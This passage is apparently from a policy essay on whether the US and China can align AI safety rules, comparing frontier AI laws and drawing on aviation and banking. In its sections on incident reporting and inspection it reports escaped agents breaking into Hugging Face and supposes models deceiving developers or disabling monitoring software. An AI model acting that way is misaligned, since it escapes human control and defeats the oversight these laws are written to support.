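On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to CNA, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

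The restrictions could matter a great deal to Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures.

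Export controls obstruct a safety agreement partly because the American and Chinese governments disagree about the purpose of the controls. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, chip controls are a safety policy, and a common rule that narrowed the American lead would make the world less safe. A Chinese official can't accept that premise, because it implies that China's progress is the danger. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian technology. She also thinks that when each side seeks security through a technological advantage, it may make both less secure.

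The controls have not ended the talks so far. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety the day the new rule took effect. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. But Xi also wants calm relations before a party leadership congress in 2027, so his restraint may not last. Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks Beijing sees officials in Washington fighting one another and does not know whom to talk to.

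The pressure kept growing after 24 November. The Standard reported that by the end of the month, Washington had proposed new duties of up to 20% on Chinese goods and members of Congress were advancing bills to track chips. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Costly promises that rivals have kept

Trade between the United States and China provides the best evidence against the rivalry argument in its general form. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, which many industries need. Both governments then suspended these measures, and the leverage they provided, as part of a truce, which they have since extended to 10 January 2027. Each could tell whether the other was complying because companies notice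 quickly when a licence or a shipment fails to arrive.

So rivals do sometimes accept obligations that are costly and easy to check. The truce is a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, since both sides know that either could reimpose its controls within weeks. It is also far from perfect. Before the Shenzhen meeting, American officials complained that China had not bought all the farm goods it had promised.

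A sceptic can answer that AI safety rules lack the features that sustain the truce. Customs officers don't see a skipped safety test, and a government that discovers the omission a year later cannot undo the lead its rival gained. This objection is strong against rules that delay development, but much weaker against a domestic reporting duty, which mainly burdens companies. Even if states accept only rules that don't burden the state, they could still adopt rules that companies would never have chosen.

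### The American objection to global rules

The sovereignty objection is about who makes a rule, so it can apply even to a rule that everyone considers sensible. At the APEC summit, Trump vowed not to permit rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA.

His position has a more careful defence than the one he gave. Americans cannot vote out the members of an international body who support a bad rule, as they can their own legislators. If every state has a vote in that body, countries without a frontier developer could impose duties whose costs fall mostly on American companies. Governments that censor their own citizens would also have a vote. Mistakes would be hard to correct, since amending an international agreement may need the consent of many governments, and AI changes faster than treaties do.

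These are good reasons to be wary of a global AI regulator, but not of matching national laws. If Congress writes an incident-reporting law that resembles a Chinese one, American voters keep their power over it, because a later Congress can repeal it. Trump's remark to Fox News about working with Xi on moderate regulation suggests that he does not object to every kind of coordination. He also told APEC leaders that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but that objection would apply equally to a purely domestic law.

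The American state has not settled on this view either. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump can still veto legislation. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship with China once the new Congress meets in January, so a Congress more willing to regulate AI may be less willing to coordinate with Beijing.

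### Rules that a few powers write for everyone else

Developing countries have nearly the opposite complaint. Their companies build few of the models covered by rules on frontier AI, but their citizens use those models, and rules negotiated by two or three powers will affect which systems they can buy and how safe those systems are. Many also suspect that safety rules will keep the leading countries ahead. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason: the treaty accepts five nuclear-armed states and forbids the weapons to every other member. A government whose researchers rely on free open-weight models could see limits on them in much the same way.

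The November chip rule is a current example. Brazil and Indonesia are not part of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, yet a Brazilian company now needs an American licence to get advanced chips for a data centre, while an American company building a data centre in Brazil may not need one.

Leaving countries out can also make a safety standard worse. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, a speaker whose region uses Spanish variants, Portuguese, Indigenous and Creole languages said that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data, according to the meeting's transcript. If American and Chinese officials agreed on a test written in English and Mandarin, a model could pass it and still give dangerous instructions to someone who asks in Quechua. The speaker also gave a reason for common standards, arguing that incompatible definitions of risk and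 incompatible audits make it harder for a country to adopt a health or court system developed elsewhere.

Cai shares part of this complaint. She argues that AI governance must include the Global South and cannot become a closed club of technological powers. She also writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. China's government wants the UN to play the central role. This fits the principle of including the Global South and also serves China's interests, since many developing countries are friendlier to Beijing than Washington's allies are. A less egalitarian essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead other countries towards effective governance.

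The American and developing-country objections are hard to satisfy together. A UN body in which every state votes would answer the complaint about exclusion, but it is what Trump means by globalist regulation. A deal between the United States and China would avoid a global authority but leave out nearly every other country. Parallel national laws could answer both objections, provided other countries help write the definitions and tests those laws use.

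### Summits and the UN

Governments have found it fairly easy to sign declarations together. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed a statement on the risks of frontier AI. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed another text, including the United States and China. At that summit, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

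None of these declarations created a legal duty, which fits the rivalry argument, but the American refusal to sign in Paris fits it less well. If states will sign any declaration that places no burden on them, the United States should have signed this one, so its government must have objected to the declaration's content or to endorsing it at all.

The UN has tried to answer the complaint about exclusion. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, under a General Assembly mandate to discuss cooperation and share good practice (United Nations, 2026). The UN justifies the forum by arguing that governance should reflect the priorities of all nations, not only those with the most advanced technology. An independent scientific panel presented a preliminary report, and the UN plans a second Dialogue in 2027. The meeting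 imposed no obligations and had no mandate to do so. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) saw the UN forum as advancing and noted that corporate leaders now take part in such meetings.

### A minimum that could survive competition

Defenders of common standards need not claim that the rivalry will fade. Liu Chong, a scholar at CICIR, has proposed a minimum framework that would survive competition between the two countries. This is a demanding requirement, because the framework would have to keep working at times like the third week of November 2026, when one government tightened chip controls and the other threatened to retaliate.

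Other Chinese scholars have suggested what such a limited approach might include. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and prefers to focus on narrow areas where both sides clearly share the risk. Her examples include technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises, talks about terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. She is particularly concerned that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai adds that exchanges should be reciprocal and limited to high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

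Most of these measures require little of governments, but they can still make a later promise harder to evade, which is a reason not to dismiss them as more empty agreements. For example, if officials define an "incident" as a model running on a computer that its developer had not authorised, they give up nothing when they sign. But once their governments have promised to report incidents, a government that says nothing when such a model reaches another country's network will be breaking its word, and the other government may be able to prove it.

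The larger danger for a minimum framework is that leaders will use it as a bargaining chip. In the 2024 talks, China's foreign ministry put its department for North American affairs in charge, ahead of the agencies that usually handle technical AI questions. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. But in August 2022 China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. If either government closed an incident channel during a similar crisis, both would lose it when they most needed it.

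Domestic reporting laws would be more durable than a diplomatic channel. If Beijing suspended the channel, Chinese companies would still have to report to Chinese regulators and American companies to American ones. Each government would remain informed about its own laboratories, and officials could later resume notifications without building a new system. A minimum framework is therefore more likely to survive if national laws contain its central duties and the diplomatic channel depends on those laws.

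### What would change each side's mind

Another official meeting summary or announcement of talks should do little to change the mind of someone persuaded by the rivalry argument. An embarrassing notification would be much better evidence against it, for example if Washington told Beijing about an escaped American model that Chinese officials had not yet detected. Even stronger evidence would be reporting laws in both countries that define an incident the same way, and that both governments kept after one of them had moved clearly ahead in AI.

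Defenders of a minimum framework should become less confident if a model causes harm across a border and the responsible government knows but stays silent, or if the United States or China suspends the channel between them over chips or Taiwan. If the two countries never enact even domestic reporting duties, convergence will have failed, but company lobbying or hostility to regulation would be a more likely cause than rivalry, since each government would benefit from its own law.

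Americans who object on grounds of sovereignty could accept a statute that Congress wrote, American courts interpret and no foreign body can amend. If they reject that too, sovereignty was not their main concern. Developing countries would need evidence that they can affect a standard before it is finished. If drafters changed a proposed test because Brazil or Indonesia objected, that would matter more to these countries than another seat at a summit.

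## How far domestic AI laws already coincide

Congress has not passed the kind of frontier AI statute that might satisfy the sovereignty objection, but three American states have, and the EU, China and South Korea also have binding AI laws. These laws agree less than summaries of them suggest. The three state laws are nearly identical, but the European, Chinese and American rules often set different requirements on the same topics, such as testing and incident reporting.

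Not all of the laws apply yet. China's Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, the EU's duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Californian and South Korean laws in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027, and Illinois delays its transparency and audit duties for a further year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

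### Which models the laws cover

The EU classifies models mainly by training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, can generate language, images or video, and can perform a wide range of tasks (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Its developer has fairly light duties, such as keeping technical documentation.

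The EU AI Act applies heavier duties to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to this class, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial one, meant to capture the most advanced models.

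The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its compute threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds. In all three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so some duties can begin before anyone outside the company has used it.

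China's binding rules have no compute threshold, so they can cover even a small model. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the main test is whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A very large model used only inside a laboratory is therefore not covered.

The American executive order of June 2026 does not use compute either. Officials use the classified benchmark of cyber capabilities mentioned earlier to decide which models it covers, and the director of the National Security Agency has the final say, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). South Korea's AI Framework Act and decree combine the approaches by considering compute, capability and effects on society, with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, GCSP reports.

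### The duties side by side

The table marks each duty as binding, voluntary or absent. The three American states share a column because their wording is so similar.

| | EU | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Binding: presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Binding: above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Voluntary: chosen by a classified cyber benchmark | Binding: generative AI services for the mainland public, whatever the compute | Binding: about 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria |
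| Testing before release | Binding: evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Binding: follow a self-written safety framework and publish a summary of risk assessments by release. No prescribed tests | Voluntary: up to 30 days of government access | Binding: security assessment and filing for some public services | Binding: assess and reduce risks across the model's life |
| Incident reporting | Binding: to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Voluntary: the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | Binding: 15 days in California (emergency services office), 72 hours in New York (financial services department), 72 hours in Illinois (emergency agency and attorney general) | Absent | Binding: general cybersecurity rules only. A duty specific to frontier models is absent | Binding: a system for handling incidents. A fixed reporting deadline is absent |
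| Outside evaluation | Voluntary: external evaluators under the Code | Binding in Illinois: yearly audit from 2028. Absent in California and New York | Voluntary: tests by a federal centre | Binding: state inspection of training data and algorithms. Independent evaluators are absent | Absent |

No duty in the last three rows is binding in all five columns, because the federal government's measures are all voluntary. Testing comes closest to being a shared binding duty in the other four columns, but the procedures are quite different.

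Brazil and India have no column because the evidence does not show that either has binding duties for frontier models. The accounts of Brazil differ, as noted earlier. Its Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, which GCSP may have counted as a law, but the Chamber of Deputies must approve it as well.

According to GCSP, India has issued guidance, and no account consulted here describes a binding frontier AI duty there. GCSP's classification is not very reliable, though, because the same sentence also lists the EU as having issued guidance, and the EU's AI Act is binding.

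### A theft that nobody has to report

Earlier sections used the example of a rule that developers must report a stolen model within 72 hours. No American state has enacted quite that rule. California's SB 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so this provision does not require a developer to tell the state about a theft that causes neither.

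GCSP overstates the agreement when it cites SB 53 as requiring reports of weight theft and loss of control. SB 53 requires these reports only when the incident causes death or injury, and the New York and Illinois definitions contain the same condition.

A developer must report two other kinds of event. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out largely unsupervised, or a model that evades control. The second is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

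In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face, as The Standard reported. If such a break-in injured nobody and did only modest damage, only the provision on deception could apply. A company's lawyers could then dispute whether the test had been designed to elicit the behaviour, and whether the agents had deceived anyone or merely used access that had been left unsecured. The definition suggested earlier, which is based on observable events, would avoid this dispute.

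The EU defines reportable incidents more broadly. Its Code of Practice gives developers who follow it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and sets separate deadlines for deaths and other harms. The EU also counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, while the American definitions leave out discrimination and privacy. One would expect these differences from the rights-based and market-and-security arguments. The lack of an American duty to report the theft of weights is more surprising, because both arguments support one.

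Deadlines differ by more than the table shows. Suppose engineers find evidence on 1 March that a reportable incident has probably happened, and confirm it on 10 March. New York's deadline runs from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief", so the report is due on 4 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, so if discovery means confirmation, the report is due on 25 March. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer can then report to the police or another suitable authority.

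These deadlines are compatible. A developer could comply with all three by reporting to each state within 72 hours, the strictest deadline.

A bigger problem for the US-China incident channel is that the reports go to state offices. California's emergency services office may forward a report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to, and New York's regulator has similar discretion. The federal government could therefore promise to warn China about incidents and then fail to report one because only a state office knew about it.

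### Four meanings of testing before release

The American state laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides when a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it reduces the danger, and how it reviews the results before release. They do not specify any dangerous-capability test. When the developer releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

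A company that promised ten tests and ran eight would break the law, while one that promised only eight would not, which gives the most careful developers a reason to promise less. The states partly offset that incentive by requiring companies to publish and justify any important change to their frameworks within 30 days.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, whether or not they have promised to do so. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* lists four additional duties for these models: evaluation, reducing risk, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to fulfil them. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still fulfil these duties and show by other means that it complies.

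Some Chinese AI services need a security assessment and a filing before launch. Beijing has shown it is willing to make companies wait. According to The Standard, Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the internet regulator finished the Interim Measures, then released several major products after the rules took effect. But these requirements belong to a system that also governs political content, so a Chinese company can meet them without showing that its model would refuse to help with a pathogen.

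The American federal scheme is the hardest to assess because the government has kept its details secret. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 30-day window comes before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be some time before public release. Mondaq reports that officials had considered 90 days. The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

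A month before Trump's AI cybersecurity order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that the government can see what a malicious user could do with a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore seems wrong to describe the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

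In practice, American officials may examine the most dangerous capabilities more closely than officials in countries with stricter statutes. Mondaq adds that developers may find it hard to refuse these examinations, since doing so could invite national-security scrutiny. But such a scheme depends on the administration that runs it, and a foreign government considering a matching law cannot read its terms.

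### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it as a chatbot in 2028 worldwide, including in mainland China. Assume that the laws have not changed by then and that the company has never trained a larger model.

The model's training used five times the EU's compute threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The company could argue that the model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes, but it would need evidence.

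The same model is at half the compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so none of the frontier duties applies. If someone used it to kill 60 people, the company would not have to file a critical safety incident report in any of them. The federal order might cover the model if it turned out to be unusually good at hacking, since compute is irrelevant there, but the company could decline to take part.

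Chinese regulators would treat the model as a public service. They might require an assessment and a filing before launch, and would impose duties on content and labelling afterwards. In South Korea, the model would fall below the reference point for the duties on frontier models, though other parts of the Act might still apply to the chatbot.

Small changes to the example alter which laws apply. If the company added 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws of the three American states would cover the model. The table compares four versions of the example.

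| Version of the model | EU | Three US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, public chatbot | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, weights published but no service | Covered | Not covered | Possibly not covered |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, public chatbot | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used only for research inside the company | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

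The second row follows from what each law counts as release. Zhao thinks publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public in China. The American laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so they would cover a sufficiently large open-weight model.

The fourth row is the most important for loss of control, because a model can cause trouble before anyone outside the company uses it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before placing them on the market. The American state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The American system, though supposedly market-driven, intervenes earliest, while the European and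 Chinese systems wait for some form of release.

The laws also apply to foreign companies. New York's covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the state laws extend to any developer with users there. If a Chinese laboratory offered the 1.1 × 10²⁶ version to New Yorkers, it would have to report incidents to New York's financial regulator, and an American company offering it in Shanghai would have to satisfy China's internet regulator. Companies that want to operate in both markets may therefore have to follow both sets of rules long before the two governments agree on shared ones.

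### State inspectors and embedded evaluators

The laws differ most on who may inspect an AI laboratory, and when. According to Zhao, China's Interim Measures regulate how providers handle and label training data, and they let regulators inspect that data and the algorithms. Regulators can inspect a company once it offers a service to the public, but the inspection can extend to how the company trained the underlying model.

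Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside American AI companies while they develop a model, with an employee's level of access, including to the training pipeline. Specified dangerous capabilities would trigger checkpoints. No American law requires this. The Standard reports that China has not proposed it and relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing.

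If a model learned to disable monitoring software in the fourth month of training, an embedded evaluator could see this within days and trigger a checkpoint. A Chinese regulator would normally have no reason to look until the company prepared to offer a service to the public, and even then might focus on data and content. TC260's framework recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it is guidance, so it gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present.

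The Chinese arrangement is stronger in another way, because its inspectors have the authority of the state, whereas a company that invites an evaluator can later restrict the evaluator's access. Congress could prevent this by legally requiring access, but it would then have to decide who appoints the evaluators and what they may tell the government.

Illinois comes between the two. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend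 on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require that the documents be read on the developer's premises.

This auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework. A dangerous model could pass the audit if the company had done both. An auditor who visits once a year is likely to find out about a failed test months after the company released the model.

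Both China and the EU allow officials to inspect AI models. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access to the source code. The European power does not depend on China's speech laws, but a company that objects to officials examining its models has reason to dislike both powers.

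Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to adopt the other's arrangement in full. The American order expressly does not require preclearance, and companies would fear for their trade secrets if government inspectors could examine training data. For Beijing, an evaluator who answered to neither the company nor the state would be unfamiliar and would have access to strategic technology. Amodei also combined his proposal with calls to block chip sales to China and prevent Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh both the package's safety benefits and its effect on competition.

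A common rule could require someone other than the developer to examine a model before release, and let each state choose the examiner. Such a rule would be easy to adopt, but unless it also specified what to look for, the United States could not infer from a Chinese inspection, nor China from an American audit, that anyone had tested for loss of control.

China may narrow the gap with its rules on AI agents. In May 2026, according to The Standard, three government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Under the policy, users are supposed to retain the final decision. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard that, if adopted, could make some of these provisions enforceable. It would also bring binding law closer to covering the dangers in the framework, which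 the Interim Measures barely address.

### Who copied whom

The evidence that New York copied California is unusually clear. The California legislature declared that its state leads the world in AI, thanks partly to its "remarkable public and private universities". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amendment that produced the final RAISE Act, makes the same claim about New York in the same words and even keeps California's reference to wildfire forecasting.

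New York's legislature first passed its own version, which also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train. California's text replaced much of it in later negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses New York's shorter reporting deadline and describes the law as another unique state standard. Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different parts of the law.

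Illinois seems to have borrowed from both California and New York. Crowell & Moring identifies California's act as a model, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law generally tracks the other two apart from the audit. The Illinois law's "reasonable belief" trigger and 72-hour limit follow New York's wording, as does its requirement that large developers file a statement of their identity and ownership. That filing is a simple form of the registration that the IDAIS scientists wanted, although it registers companies instead of individual models.

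The 10²⁶ figure is older than all three laws. McDermott traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order, so the states preserved a federal number after Trump revoked the order. South Korea's figure is similar, but the similarity alone doesn't show whether officials took it from the same order or chose a convenient round number that separated the largest models from the rest.

There is less evidence that the laws had common drafters. A California Legislature analysis (2025) names three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53. This shows that outside groups promoted the California bill, but not that they wrote the New York or Illinois laws, where copying is enough to explain the resemblance. Company practice may also be a common source. The California and New York legislatures both noted that major developers had already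 published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the European Code asks for a similar document.

The three American laws should count as roughly one case in judging whether states with different foundations can converge, because they come from the same political tradition and largely from the same text. The EU's law also combines a compute threshold with testing and reporting, but its threshold, definitions and idea of harm are different. Lawmakers may have borrowed the general approach or reached it separately. The Chinese measures have a different trigger and purpose, and no available evidence suggests that they share a drafting history with the American laws.

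Legislatures can also make their laws compatible without copying. California may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. From January 2027, its technology department must review the 10²⁶ threshold every year and consider the thresholds in international standards. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would go further. As introduced in February 2026, it would treat developers that agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements as having met its own requirements to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would also protect these developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

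## What aviation, banking and human rights show about adopted standards

Even if the United States, China and the EU enacted identical reporting duties, companies could still fail to report and regulators could still fail to enforce the rules. Aviation, banking and human rights offer some evidence of how likely this is. Democracies, one-party states and monarchies have been writing the same standards in these fields into their laws for decades, and researchers have studied the results.

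### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets standards for pilots' licences, aircraft, airports and accident investigations. Each of its 193 member states writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own airlines. A state that finds a standard impractical may depart from it, but under Article 38 of the convention it must tell ICAO immediately.

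The United States uses this right openly. According to the FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures*, some American airline pilots with less experience than ICAO requires receive a licence that notes the shortfall. Other governments can then decide whether to accept it.

Many states have struggled even to disclose how their rules differ from ICAO standards. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper, attributed this to frequent amendments, ambiguous wording, translation and untrained staff. ICAO itself took an average of 22 months in some cases to publish the differences states had reported. More than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and reporting differences, according to the GlobalSpec summary of a later ICAO manual. A state can therefore fail to meet a standard, or even fail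 to notice that it has, without intending to deceive.

Since 1999, ICAO has also audited national regulators. Its auditors recently used a list of 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives averages for 159 states.

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
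| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Surveillance of airlines and others | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Overall | 62.5% | 68.7% |

States have done better at passing laws than at fixing the problems their inspectors find. Progress can also be lost. Between successive audits, 50 scores rose by an average of about 21 points, while 39 fell by an average of about 15.

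The audit scores measure a regulator's procedures, which are only indirectly related to flight safety. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported a score of 70.05%, lower than its previous one, although the auditors identified no significant safety issues.

Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the audits began, but ICAO gives better technology and other safety measures part of the credit, and we can't know how many accidents there would have been without audits. Annual death tolls are also a poor guide to the audits' effect. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* (2026) reports that fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4 in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people.

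The clearest evidence of changed conduct comes from countries whose airlines lost access to foreign airspace. Governments can close their airspace to foreign airlines, which ICAO cannot do. The European Commission can ban all of a country's airlines from the EU if it concludes that the country's regulator cannot do its job. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* reported that 126 airlines from 16 countries were under such bans in June 2026.

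That month the Commission lifted its 20-year ban on Kyrgyz airlines. As part of its effort to end the ban, Kyrgyzstan's regulator had suspended the operating certificates of five local airlines, leaving only seven active, according to ch-aviation (2026). A government doesn't normally ground nearly half of its own airlines just to comply on paper, so the ban probably changed what the regulator did, though slowly.

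Chinese law recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements at least match ICAO's, and the EU has a similar regulation (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). Chinese and European officials can therefore accept each other's pilots without agreeing about anything else.

### Bank capital and mock compliance

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the agreement, although it was not a treaty.

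Suppose a country has adopted the Basel rule word for word, and one of its banks has $80 million in capital against $1 billion in loans, all counted at full weight. That is exactly the required 8%. Borrowers then stop repaying $50 million. If the bank writes off those loans, its capital falls to $30 million against $950 million in loans, or about 3.2%. But if its supervisor lets it keep describing the loans as sound, it still reports 8% even though it is close to failure.

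The political economist Andrew Walter studied the gap between adopting standards and following them in his 2008 book *Governing Finance*. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards under pressure from the International Monetary Fund and foreign investors. Walter found that the result was often mock compliance, in which governments adopted the rules but regulators and companies behaved much as before. This was most likely when real compliance would be expensive for domestic companies and outsiders would struggle to detect noncompliance. Compliance was better with standards for publishing economic data, because the work fell mainly on government agencies and any investor could see whether the figures had appeared.

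The Basel Committee later began reviewing its members' rules. It rated China's capital rules compliant in 2013 and the EU's "materially non-compliant" in 2014, which one would not predict from their political foundations. The EU lost no market access as a result. A critical review may embarrass a large economy, but without a sanction that economy can leave its rules unchanged.

Even identical rules left banks with a lot of discretion. In another 2013 exercise, the Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their methods differed enough to move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. AI developers who choose their own tests have at least as much discretion.

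### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, has 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries examine a state's laws, then judge separately whether its authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes. FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses.

A listing makes banks elsewhere more cautious about the listed country. They may ask more questions about a payment or close an account, which can hurt the country's businesses even if no government imposes sanctions. The political scientist Julia Morse has found that listed countries tightened their laws on terrorist financing faster than others did. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

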